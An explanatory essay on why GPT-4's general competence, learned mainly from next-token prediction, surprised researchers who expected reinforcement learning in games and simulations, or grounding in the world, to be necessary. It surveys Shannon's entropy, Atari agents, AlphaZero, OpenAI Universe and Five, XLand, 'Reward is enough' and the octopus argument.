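# Why GPT-4's general competence surprised researchers who expected reinforcement learning and interaction to be necessary

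## Predicting text and learning from reward: the two kinds of training

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a large language model, a neural network that takes in text, or text and images, and produces text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it passed a simulated bar exam, scoring around the top tenth of test takers, wrote working Python functions, and explained the joke in a photograph of a smartphone with an outdated monitor plug in its charging port. Most of its training consisted of predicting the next piece of text in a document. OpenAI then trained it further using people's preferences between answers.

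Through the 2010s, many AI researchers expected general ability to come from programs that act in an environment, receive rewards and improve by trial and error. Such programs beat the best human players at Go and at several video games. But a program that had mastered one game usually had to learn another from scratch. The puzzle is why predicting text, which looked like a more passive kind of training, produced broader ability.

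### Next-token prediction

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, up from about 50,000 in GPT-3. Given some text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, software compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to give that token a higher probability. This repeats over trillions of tokens.

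The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of N tokens x₁, …, x_N it is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. Suppose a document contains the words "put the kettle on and". If the model gives "on" a probability of 1/2 after "kettle", the loss on that token is 1 bit. If it then gives "and" a probability of 1/4, the loss is 2 bits, and the average over the two tokens is 1.5. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1 and about 10 bits when it gives it a probability of one in a thousand, so confident mistakes raise the average a lot. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of 15.6 bits on every token.

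The measure comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he tested how predictable English is by having a person guess passages letter by letter. With no preceding letters, the best first guess (a space) is right about 18% of the time. With 100 letters of context, the person's first guess was right 80% of the time. Treating the 26 letters as equally likely gives an uncertainty of 4.7 bits per letter, and Shannon estimated that long context reduces it to roughly one bit. The person relied on familiarity with English words, idioms and grammar, and made most mistakes at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations are possible.

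The same holds for a language model. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that knowing only how common each token is would bring the loss down to about 11 bits, and that a large model reaches something like 3 late in training. The difference has to come from context. Spelling and grammar account for some of it, but a model that has absorbed some chemistry will also better predict the next word of a chemistry textbook, and one that can add will better predict the last line of a sum. Training doesn't target these skills directly, but they help lower the loss. Before large models existed, nobody could say how many of them a network would pick up and how far it would rely on surface patterns.

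This first, broad stage of training is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A program writes with a base model by picking a token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Any task that can be expressed in text can then become a prediction problem. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues gave the model an instruction or a few worked examples and let it complete further cases "simply by predicting what comes next".

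### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from a different problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, describes it as learning which actions to take in each situation to maximise a numerical reward. The learner gets no examples of correct behaviour and has to discover what works by trying.

The formal setup has an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step t the agent receives an observation of the environment's state, S_t, and chooses an action, A_t. One step later it receives a reward, R_{t+1}, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In a task with a natural end, such as a game, the textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the return as the sum of the rewards still to come:

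G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T

The aim is a policy with the highest expected return, meaning the highest average over whatever chance is involved.

One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, return to its charger. Each can earns +1, and running out of battery, which means somebody has to rescue the robot, earns −3. Suppose a search on low charge collects two cans when it succeeds and drains the battery half the time. The expected immediate reward is then ½ × 2 + ½ × (−3) = −0.5. Recharging earns 0 but makes the next search safe. A robot that considers only the next reward might wait for a can instead, which could earn more immediately but less over the day. The robot isn't given these odds, so it has to estimate them by acting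 many times and keeping track of the results.

Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward only the outcome they want. A chess program should get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no bonus for capturing pieces, since it might otherwise learn to capture pieces and lose. But after a sixty-move defeat, the program has only a single −1 to learn from, which doesn't identify the bad move. An agent also faces a dilemma that the book's opening chapter, *Introduction*, treats as unique to RL. The agent earns reward by repeating what has worked, but finds better actions only by trying ones it has not yet taken.

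This framework doesn't require a body. The environment can be a board game or an oil refinery, and even a robot's motors usually count as part of the environment. So the view that AI needs reward is separate from the view that it needs a body, although one person can hold both.

### Feedback, data and goals

Pretraining gives feedback at every token, while RL may give one number at the end of a long episode. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks then at Facebook, used to illustrate the gap with a cake. In the version from LeCun (2019), in *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning*, RL is the cherry, with "a few bits for some samples". Learning from human labels is the icing, at 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. The cake itself is self-supervised learning, in which a system predicts some parts of its data from other parts, at millions of bits per sample. Next-token prediction is a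 form of self-supervised learning, though LeCun's millions refer to frames of video, and a token of text carries at most 16 bits or so. According to the same slides, RL agents needed the equivalent of 83 hours of play on Atari video games to match what people achieve in 15 minutes.

If an agent succeeds with probability p, the result of one attempt carries on average −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits of information. That is 1 bit when success and failure are equally likely, about 0.01 bits when the agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and 0 bits when it never succeeds. Researchers call reward sparse when an agent reaches it by chance so rarely that it has almost nothing to learn from. Ord applied the same reasoning to recent language models that write 10,000 tokens of working before a single right-or-wrong check, and got under 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in late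 pretraining.

These bit counts are upper limits on what a system could learn, and they wrongly treat all bits as equally valuable. Ord grants that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth little. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, goes further, arguing that a success signal concerns exactly what the trainer wants, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting every token has no bearing on any particular task. On this account, a few relevant bits can greatly improve a model that is already capable. An agent that starts from nothing is worse off because it must get perception, knowledge and skill from the same small signal. The bit count is thus a good explanation of why RL from scratch was slow, but a much weaker guide to what a model would learn from text.

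The two methods also differ in where the data come from. In pretraining the documents already exist, and a bad prediction doesn't change which token comes next. An RL agent produces its own data by acting. If it behaves badly, it mostly sees and learns from the results of bad behaviour, and can get stuck. It also needs an environment to act in, and as LeCun notes in his slides, nobody can run the real world faster than real time, which is why so much of the work took place in games and simulations. But an RL agent can discover things that no person has written down. Sutton and Barto thought this decisive in "uncharted territory", where there are no examples of correct behaviour.

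The two kinds of training also differ in what they count as success. A model trained to predict the records of amateur chess games lowers its loss by predicting the amateur's blunders, because its standard of correctness is the text. An RL agent rewarded for winning has no reason to copy those blunders. Sutton pressed this point on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview. Patel proposed that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this is not a goal, because predicting tokens does not influence them. Patel conceded that it is not a goal about the external world.

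That is a fair description of pretraining. We can conclude less from it about the finished model, because much of the text the model learned to continue records people pursuing goals, and a user can ask the model to continue a plan.

### General competence and three claims about text

The general competence that surprised people in GPT-4 was usable performance on many unrelated tasks without separate training for each. The lack of separate training matters most. Brown and colleagues explain that before GPT-3, a language model typically needed further training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of a new task to get strong results on it.

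Game-playing agents mostly failed this condition. Agent57, a DeepMind system from 2020, could learn any of 57 Atari games with one algorithm, but MIT Technology Review pointed out that it had to retrain for each of them. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes the nearest thing to an exception, agents that had played about 700,000 different games in a simulated world of ramps, cubes and pyramids. They could then make progress in games they had never played, including hide and seek, without retraining. But they did not meet the other half of the definition, which requires unrelated tasks, because every game took place in the same kind of world and most mainly involved moving, finding or hiding things.

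Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, put generality into a formula. Let f_M(t) be the performance of model M on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Q be a probability distribution over tasks. The generality of M is its expected performance when Q supplies the task:

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

This definition is attractive partly because it does not assume that a hidden trait called intelligence explains the scores. But the average can mislead, because a system that scores 0.5 on everything ties with one that is perfect on half the tasks and useless on the rest. Dhar and colleagues therefore also want to know how success falls off as tasks get harder. The result also depends heavily on the tasks in Q, which suit GPT-4 if they are all written but not if they include folding laundry.

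The range of tasks a system can do is also separate from how well it does them. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) scheme grades systems on both. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), it places AlphaGo, the company's Go program, at "Virtuoso Narrow AI". The version in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) puts ChatGPT at "Emerging AGI", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks. General competence requires only this level. It is a weaker notion than human-level intelligence, which *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argues current models have reached.

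People who doubted that such competence could come from text often ran together three claims:

- (a) Predicting text cannot give a system an understanding of meaning. Text relates words to other words, and on this view meaning also needs grounding, a link between words and the things they stand for.
- (b) Predicting text cannot give general problem solving, the ability to work out answers to new problems in many fields.
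- (c) Predicting text cannot give the ability to pursue goals over many steps, which involves acting, noticing what happened and changing course.

Each claim depends on different evidence. Exam results are direct evidence about general problem solving, provided the questions were not in the training data. They provide little evidence about long pursuit of a goal, because an exam question ends once it is answered. Someone who holds that meaning requires contact with the world can accept every score and still deny that the model understands. "Cannot" may also mean that no amount of text would ever be enough, that the text and computing power within reach would not be enough, or only that prediction would need something added to it.

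LeCun's position was of this last kind. The 2019 slides call prediction "the essence of Intelligence", and LeCun expected the next advance to come from self-supervised learning. Because that theory treated prediction as central and reward as minor, the success of a model trained mostly by prediction did not in itself count against it. LeCun's doubts were about the text models that existed at the time. In a 2022 press interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, LeCun accepted that token prediction might be a component of a future intelligent system but thought it was "missing essential pieces". *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) lists reasoning, planning and behaviour driven by objectives among the things people and animals can do.

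Sutton's objection is more fundamental, and it treats solving problems and pursuing goals as almost the same thing. He favours the definition of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A system without goals is not intelligent under this definition, even if it passes many exams. In the interview with Patel, Sutton made a partial exception for mathematics, where a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he said that a system has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience.

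## 2013–2019: reinforcement learning in games and simulated computers as the expected route

Between 2013 and 2019, reinforcement learning (RL) agents went from playing simple video games to beating the world's best players at Go and at Dota 2, a team strategy game. Earlier game programs had relied on knowledge that experts wrote by hand, but these agents learned mostly by playing. Many people at DeepMind and OpenAI, which produced most of these results, thought this suggested a route to general intelligence. Researchers would give agents richer and more varied environments until the agents could earn reward only by becoming generally capable.

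### Atari games

The best-known success of RL before 2013 was TD-Gammon, a program from the early 1990s that learned backgammon by playing itself. Similar attempts in chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice expose a program to a wide range of positions. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) gave them reason to reconsider. It described a DeepMind agent that played seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The agent received only the screen's pixels, changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible actions.

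The agent's network estimates how much reward will follow each possible action. Its training target comes from the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_{a′} Q*(s′, a′) ]

Q*(s, a) is the highest expected return after taking action a in situation s. The immediate reward is r, the next situation is s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose firing now earns no points but leads to a screen for which the network's estimate is 5 points. With γ = 0.99, training moves the estimate for firing towards 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. Value spreads backwards, step by step, from the moments when the score changes. But the agent has to reach such a moment first, and it starts by pressing buttons at random.

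Training lasted 10 million frames, which is at least 46 hours of play at the console's 60 frames per second. The agent beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three. Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and settings for every game, which made the method look general, but they had to train a separate network for each one. An agent that had learned Breakout had to start again for Pong, although both games consist of hitting a ball with a bat.

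The method worked poorly on some Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past several ladders and a rolling skull to reach a key before scoring anything, and random button-pressing almost never gets that far. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, got substantially better results on the game by starting the agent from points that human players had already reached.

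### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games and then improved by playing itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without the human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in a program called AlphaZero.

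AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each training move, the program uses the rules to explore 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has tried less often. The share of the search that each move receives, π, is usually a better guide than p was. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network to reduce

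(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. The first part pulls the estimate towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. A better network then makes for a better search, which gives the network better targets. The second part has the same form as a language model's loss, with the moves that the search preferred in place of the next token.

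Playing against itself also gave AlphaZero an opponent of its own strength at every stage. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and gets the same score of −1 each time. Against an equal opponent, AlphaZero won some games and lost others, so it could learn from the results even in its first games, when it played randomly.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. It also played 24 million training games of shogi and 21 million of Go. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, a world-champion program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

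Silver and Hubert's team trained a separate AlphaZero for each game. The chess network outputs probabilities only for 4,672 encoded chess moves, so it cannot represent a move in Go. AlphaZero's search also needs exact rules to work out the result of each move, and nobody can write down such rules for an office or a conversation.

### OpenAI's plan for one general agent

OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in December 2015, set out to overcome this narrowness. In its technical goals of June 2016, it proposed to measure intelligence by how well an agent achieves its user's goals "in a wide range of environments". It planned to base this measure on Gym, its collection of RL environments, with a shared format for observations and actions so that one agent could run in all of them. The other goals were a robot that does basic housework, an agent that understands language well enough to carry out complex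 instructions, and a single agent that can solve a wide variety of games.

OpenAI expected the games to require advances in generative models (models that learn to produce data resembling their training data) as well as in RL. It saw promising methods for translation and question answering, but none for holding a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions, which it expected to require new learning algorithms. GPT-4 later showed a good deal of all three abilities, and most of its training used next-token prediction, an objective that already existed in 2016.

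In December 2016 OpenAI released *Universe*, a platform for training such an agent. It offered about 1,000 environments, including Flash games, browser tasks and the video game GTA V. In each, the agent saw the pixels of a screen and operated a keyboard and mouse, so in principle one agent could learn anything that people do on a computer. Rewards were harder to supply. Only about 100 of the Flash games had them at release, and OpenAI had to train a separate network to read the scores off the screen.

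In the announcement, OpenAI said the problem with existing agents was that they "don't carry their experience along with them to new tasks". Researchers normally started an agent from scratch and let it "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials". OpenAI remarked that AlphaGo could beat anyone at Go, but nobody could teach it another board game just by telling it the rules. OpenAI proposed training agents on a wide range of tasks so that they would build up knowledge of the world and reusable strategies.

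Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, predicted in MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016) that the work would lead to "general-purpose algorithms" that could then be used for robotics and language processing. His co-founder Greg Brockman thought an agent that did well across a rich enough set of tasks must have learned something general. OpenAI's Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI*, that AI's "new strategic battleground is about environments and computation, rather than static datasets". He pointed out that Facebook and DeepMind were building environments based on the StarCraft games, and that Microsoft had turned Minecraft into one.

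OpenAI correctly identified the knowledge that agents lacked but was mistaken about where it would come from. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were trained on text, the kind of static dataset that Clark thought was becoming less important.

Emma Brunskill, an RL specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review at the time that Universe was "super-exciting" but doubted that it would lead to a fully general AI. An agent that learns by trial and error makes many mistakes, and outside a simulation these can hurt people. "I don't want to have a million students not learn fractions," Brunskill said.

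LeCun objected that RL's occasional rewards carry far too little information to build the detailed model of the world that a system needs. In the same week as Universe's release, at the NIPS machine-learning conference in Barcelona, he presented an early version of his cake comparison, in which RL was only the cherry. GPT-4's training fits these proportions well, since it consisted of a great deal of prediction followed by a comparatively small amount of learning from people's judgements. LeCun was right about the kind of learning, but he chiefly had in mind predicting video and the physical world, and did not expect text to be such a good source to learn from.

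### Why random clicking failed

The difficulty was clearest in World of Bits, Universe's set of browser tasks. It included 80 small exercises, from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a simulated email program, and OpenAI had begun work on harder ones, such as finding a flight on an airline's website. In some of these tasks, RL agents faced what OpenAI called "difficult exploration problems". Behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to copy people's actions in recorded demonstrations, could solve the same tasks.

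A calculation shows why. Suppose a task requires 8 correct clicks in a row, each from 20 options, with a single reward at the end. An agent that clicks at random succeeds with probability

(1/20)⁸ ≈ 1 in 26 billion

At two clicks a second, the agent would take about 3,200 years on average to succeed once. A thousand copies in parallel would take over three years, or about 73 years if the task required a ninth click. Every attempt before the first success gets a reward of 0, so the agent has no basis for favoring one click over another. Universe was harder because its agents had to steer a pointer around a 1,024-by-768-pixel screen.

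One remedy is to reward partial progress. If every correct click earned a point and wrong clicks did no damage, the agent would need about 20 tries per step, or 160 clicks in total, which would take less than a minute and a half. But someone would have to specify what counts as progress in every task, which is impractical for a general-purpose agent.

Imitation also makes an agent's first attempts much better than random. An agent that has learned from demonstrations to get each click right 80% of the time completes all eight clicks in 0.8⁸, or 17%, of attempts, so it earns a reward about once in six tries, which is often enough for RL to improve it. OpenAI had noticed this, and described demonstrations as extremely useful for giving agents sensible behaviour before switching to RL. But demonstrations only helped with tasks similar to the ones recorded. A recording of someone booking a flight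 doesn't teach an agent to edit a spreadsheet. Language models later provided a starting point that covered a much wider range of tasks.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the browser part of Universe, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that the whole turn to RL on games was "a misstep" that the early OpenAI shared. He had been suspicious of games even then, because he wanted an agent that could do something like an accountant's work and did not see how games would lead to it. But he thinks his own project was also far too early because, as he put it, "your reward is too sparse and you just won't learn." He thinks the network first needed representations, the internal features it uses to interpret a screen or an instruction. Developers now get these by pretraining a language model, and only then train it to use a computer.

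OpenAI's later work mostly supports his view. In 2017 its researchers ended their paper on World of Bits by admitting that "the gap between agents and humans remains large". The company later returned to the problem with its ChatGPT agent, whose computer-use part had the codename "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*. Issa Fulford of OpenAI explained that a model must already be able to do tasks at a basic level before RL begins. However, her colleague Casey Chu estimated that training also used roughly 100,000 times more computation than in 2017. The early agents lacked both good representations and computing power, so their failure doesn't show how much each mattered.

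### OpenAI Five and the power of scale

OpenAI's greatest success with RL came in a single video game, Dota 2. Two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes, and each team sees only part of the map. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made around 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 80 moves in a typical chess game. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none.

OpenAI Five learned with an existing algorithm from about 45,000 years of play against itself over ten months. Its developers had expected to need new ideas, such as hierarchical RL, in which an agent sets itself subgoals, but OpenAI (2019) reported that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". A central lesson of language models would also be that a known method could go much further with more computation.

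But *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes several ways the team had made the problem easier. The program received about 16,000 numbers describing the game at each step, so it didn't have to interpret a screen. It followed hand-written rules when choosing which items to buy. A win or loss after 20,000 decisions is a very sparse reward, so the team added rewards for intermediate events, such as collecting resources, and found them important for success. In effect, the team used its knowledge of Dota to solve the sparse-reward problem that had made random clicking fail in the browser.

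Some of OpenAI Five's skill carried over to new conditions. The program had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, but it could play alongside people. It also won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, or 99% excluding games its opponents abandoned. Yet it played only 17 of the game's 117 characters. OpenAI tried to expand the pool to 25, but by the championship match the program had reached only about the level of the top 5% of players with the new characters, which was below professional standard. The program could do nothing outside Dota, and OpenAI acknowledged that training on so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment".

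### XLand and the attempt at breadth

The most serious attempt to train broadly capable agents with reinforcement learning came from DeepMind in 2021, a year after GPT-3. Its researchers thought earlier agents were narrow because they had too few training tasks, so they built XLand, a simulated world of ramps and cubes, to generate tasks automatically.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) built each game from a small set of relations: being near something, on it, holding it or seeing it. These applied to players, floors and objects in three colours and four shapes, and could be combined with "and", "or" and "not". One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is to stay unseen. The agent received its goal as part of its input, so a researcher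 could give it a new game, as long as it was built from XLand's relations and objects, and expect it to play. OpenAI had said nobody could do this with AlphaGo.

Even here, the agent learned nothing useful from RL on randomly chosen tasks alone. The training software had to keep selecting tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. Early in training, it also rewarded the agent for achieving a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged exploration. Each agent in the final generation took 200 billion steps, or about 850 years of play at XLand's normal speed.

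The agents earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve, but this is a low bar, since satisfying the goal for a single moment was enough. The results on games that the researchers wrote by hand are more informative. Without further training, the agent scored 39% of a generous upper limit. After 30 minutes of practice on each game, it scored 77%, while an agent trained from scratch for the same time scored about 9% and usually earned no reward.

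The habits that transferred were mainly general ones, such as searching, following other players and rearranging objects until the goal was met. In one test the agent had to reach a platform with no ramp. It threw objects about until a slab landed against the edge, froze the slab in place and climbed up. It failed when a task needed several ramps. It also fell into an inescapable chasm, having never met such a trap in training. At first it could not lure another player to a chosen spot, but it learned to after half an hour of practice.

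Stooke and colleagues describe their method as a form of pretraining by RL, so, like the builders of language models, they thought broad training should come first. But XLand's billions of possible tasks all came from the handful of relations and shapes that its designers had put in, while web text already covered an enormous range of subjects without anyone having to design it.

### "Reward is enough"

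The fullest defence of the RL view also appeared in 2021. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, included Sutton and the leader of the AlphaGo and AlphaZero work, David Silver. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and rewards can express a very wide range of goals.
2. In a rich environment, even a simple reward demands many abilities. A squirrel that minimises its hunger must recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves.
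3. An agent that maximises reward well in such an environment must therefore have these abilities, and the choice of reward hardly matters. Collecting round pebbles could eventually require an understanding of tides, tools and persuasion.
4. The most general way to maximise reward is to learn how by trial and error.
5. A powerful enough RL agent in a rich enough environment should therefore develop general intelligence.

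The first three steps describe what a successful agent would be like, and they are hard to dispute if one accepts the definition of intelligence. The fifth step is harder to reach. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and the clicking example shows that the amount can be hopelessly large even for a simple task. They reply that an agent can also learn from other signals, for instance by predicting what it will observe, but then much of the learning comes from prediction. A critic in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) found the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that Silver and colleagues repeated it without specific evidence. That is somewhat unfair, because they cite AlphaZero, which discovered many aspects of Go from wins and losses alone, although Go has exact rules and can be played millions of times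 in a day.

Silver and colleagues knew about GPT-3 and credited predictive models with real progress on language, but they doubted that such models would be sufficient. They argued that people use language to get things done, often in response to what they see around them, and that new situations will call for uses of language that no collection of text contains. They also argued that prediction on its own gives no principle for choosing actions, and that learning from a fixed dataset is enough only for problems whose solutions are already largely in the data.

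These doubts are separate from the main thesis, that reward is enough for intelligence. Even if that is true, something else might be enough too, so GPT-4's success could not refute it. GPT-4's success bears much more on the claim about fixed datasets. Silver and colleagues argued that a large record of squirrels collecting nuts, for example, would be unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. That is true of a record of squirrels, but OpenAI trained its models on text that also included explanations of engineering and many accounts of people working out how to build things.

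## Before 2023: the argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Silver and colleagues doubted that a fixed collection of text would contain the answers to new problems. Researchers in linguistics, cognitive science and robotics had an older objection, that text does not even contain the meanings of its words. On this view, a model trained on everything ever written could produce fluent sentences without understanding what they were about. Many of these researchers also expected this lack of understanding to cause mistakes.

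### Symbols without a world

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language, using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more symbols, never to a horse or a bowl of rice. Harnad was writing about programs that manipulated symbols by hand-written rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that he thought combining symbols with neural networks could solve the problem. His argument concerns claim (a), that predicting text cannot give an understanding of meaning. It leaves open how much a system could do with symbols it doesn't understand.

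Roboticists came to a similar view by another route. Rodney Brooks of MIT argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that see and move well, but comparatively little time after that to produce language and reasoning. He concluded that researchers should start with robots that perceive and act in the real world. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could play checkers and do well on intelligence tests but lacked a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This contrast is now called Moravec's paradox. If Brooks was right, abstract ability should have come last, built on perception and action. That is a version of claim (b), that predicting text cannot give general problem solving, and GPT-4 is strong evidence against it. GPT-4 does fit Moravec's paradox well, since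 it can pass exams but can't fold laundry.

The grounding view also had supporters at OpenAI while it was building Universe. In *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning*, Gauthier and Mordatch (2016) counted an agent as understanding language only if it could use language to achieve its goals, which ties claim (a) to claim (c), about pursuing goals over many steps. They described an agent that knows its surroundings only through text and is carrying a box of eggs. It asks whether there is a table nearby and puts the box on it, but the table is missing a leg, so the box slides off and the eggs break. The agent could have asked about the legs, but then it should perhaps also have asked whether the table was on fire, and a picture would have shown both.

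This is a good argument that a written description leaves out much of a particular scene, and it applies to GPT-4 as much as to earlier systems. It doesn't show that text lacks general knowledge about tables, such as what happens to eggs on a sloping one.

### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), used the dictionary argument against language models. Their paper came out of a long Twitter discussion in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, and won a prize at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference.

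Bender and Koller define the form of language as anything observable, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are whatever speakers want to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, so M consists of pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. To do this, listeners use another relation, C, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning. Conventionally, "It's cold in here" means that the temperature is low. But a guest who says it beside an open window probably wants the host to close the window. The host works this out from the conventional meaning, the situation and a guess about the guest's wishes.

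A language model is trained only on the expressions, without the intents, the window or the cold air. Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn either relation from this data, and that more text wouldn't help.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates this argument with a thought experiment about an octopus. A and B, two English speakers on separate desert islands, chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said. When a bear attacks, A, who has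 only some sticks, asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus doesn't understand the question, and its reply is useless.

Until the bear example, the argument concerns claim (a). With the bear, Bender and Koller also predict that not knowing meanings will lead to wrong answers, a testable prediction that concerns claim (b). They asked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, the bear question, and one of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", a problem they thought was beyond "any pure LM".

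That prediction had already failed when Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020. In May, Brown and colleagues had reported that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Given examples in the prompt, it also got about 80% of three-digit sums right. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17, so GPT-3 had evidently learned at least part of a procedure for addition. Bender and Koller had reasoned that a system without meaning would need to memorise infinitely many replies, because people constantly say new things. A network can avoid this by learning a procedure that works on inputs it has never seen.

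Their other example was a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub without ever seeing a program run. They thought such a model could not work out what a program would output. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a model might learn from these, but they counted the tests as partial grounding and thought developers would have to equip the model to recognise them. Ordinary pretraining seems to have been enough for models to learn a good deal about what code does. Gu, Rozière and colleagues found in *CRUXEval* (2024) that GPT-4 could predict the output of 81% of short Python functions when it reasoned step by step. If unit tests count as partial grounding, so should the worked answers and reports of experiments that are common on the web, in which case very little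 real text is form alone.

Bender and Koller also argued that children learn words by attending to things together with an adult. They cited a report that Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German from it. This is good evidence about children, but a model is trained on far more words than any child hears, so it may not need the same help.

### World scopes and human-like learning

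While Bender and Koller argued from a definition of meaning, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, tried to say what kinds of experience text leaves out. They start from a saying common in language-processing courses, "You can't learn language from the radio", and describe five "world scopes", each of which gives a learner more to learn from:

1. **Corpus:** small, carefully prepared collections of text.
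2. **Internet:** web text in general, where most research on language took place, including GPT-3.
3. **Perception:** sights and sounds as well. A learner could now judge whether a car will fit through a particular tunnel.
4. **Embodiment:** the ability to act. By throwing things, a learner could find out whether a paper or a ceramic plate makes the better frisbee.
5. **Social:** other people who react. A toddler learns the force of "You're so lame!" partly by saying it to someone.

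"Experience Grounds Language" says that meaning comes from people's use of words to communicate, which is an argument for claim (a). But it also predicts that learners in the second scope will get specific questions wrong, and says that progress from text was slowing. Its evidence for the slowdown was LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Three models with between 1.5 billion and 17 billion parameters (adjustable weights) all scored below 68%, within a few points of each other, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored only 8 points higher than the best of them. However, this was GPT-3's score without examples in the prompt. With examples it reached 86%, according to Brown and colleagues, so progress was slowing much less than it seemed.

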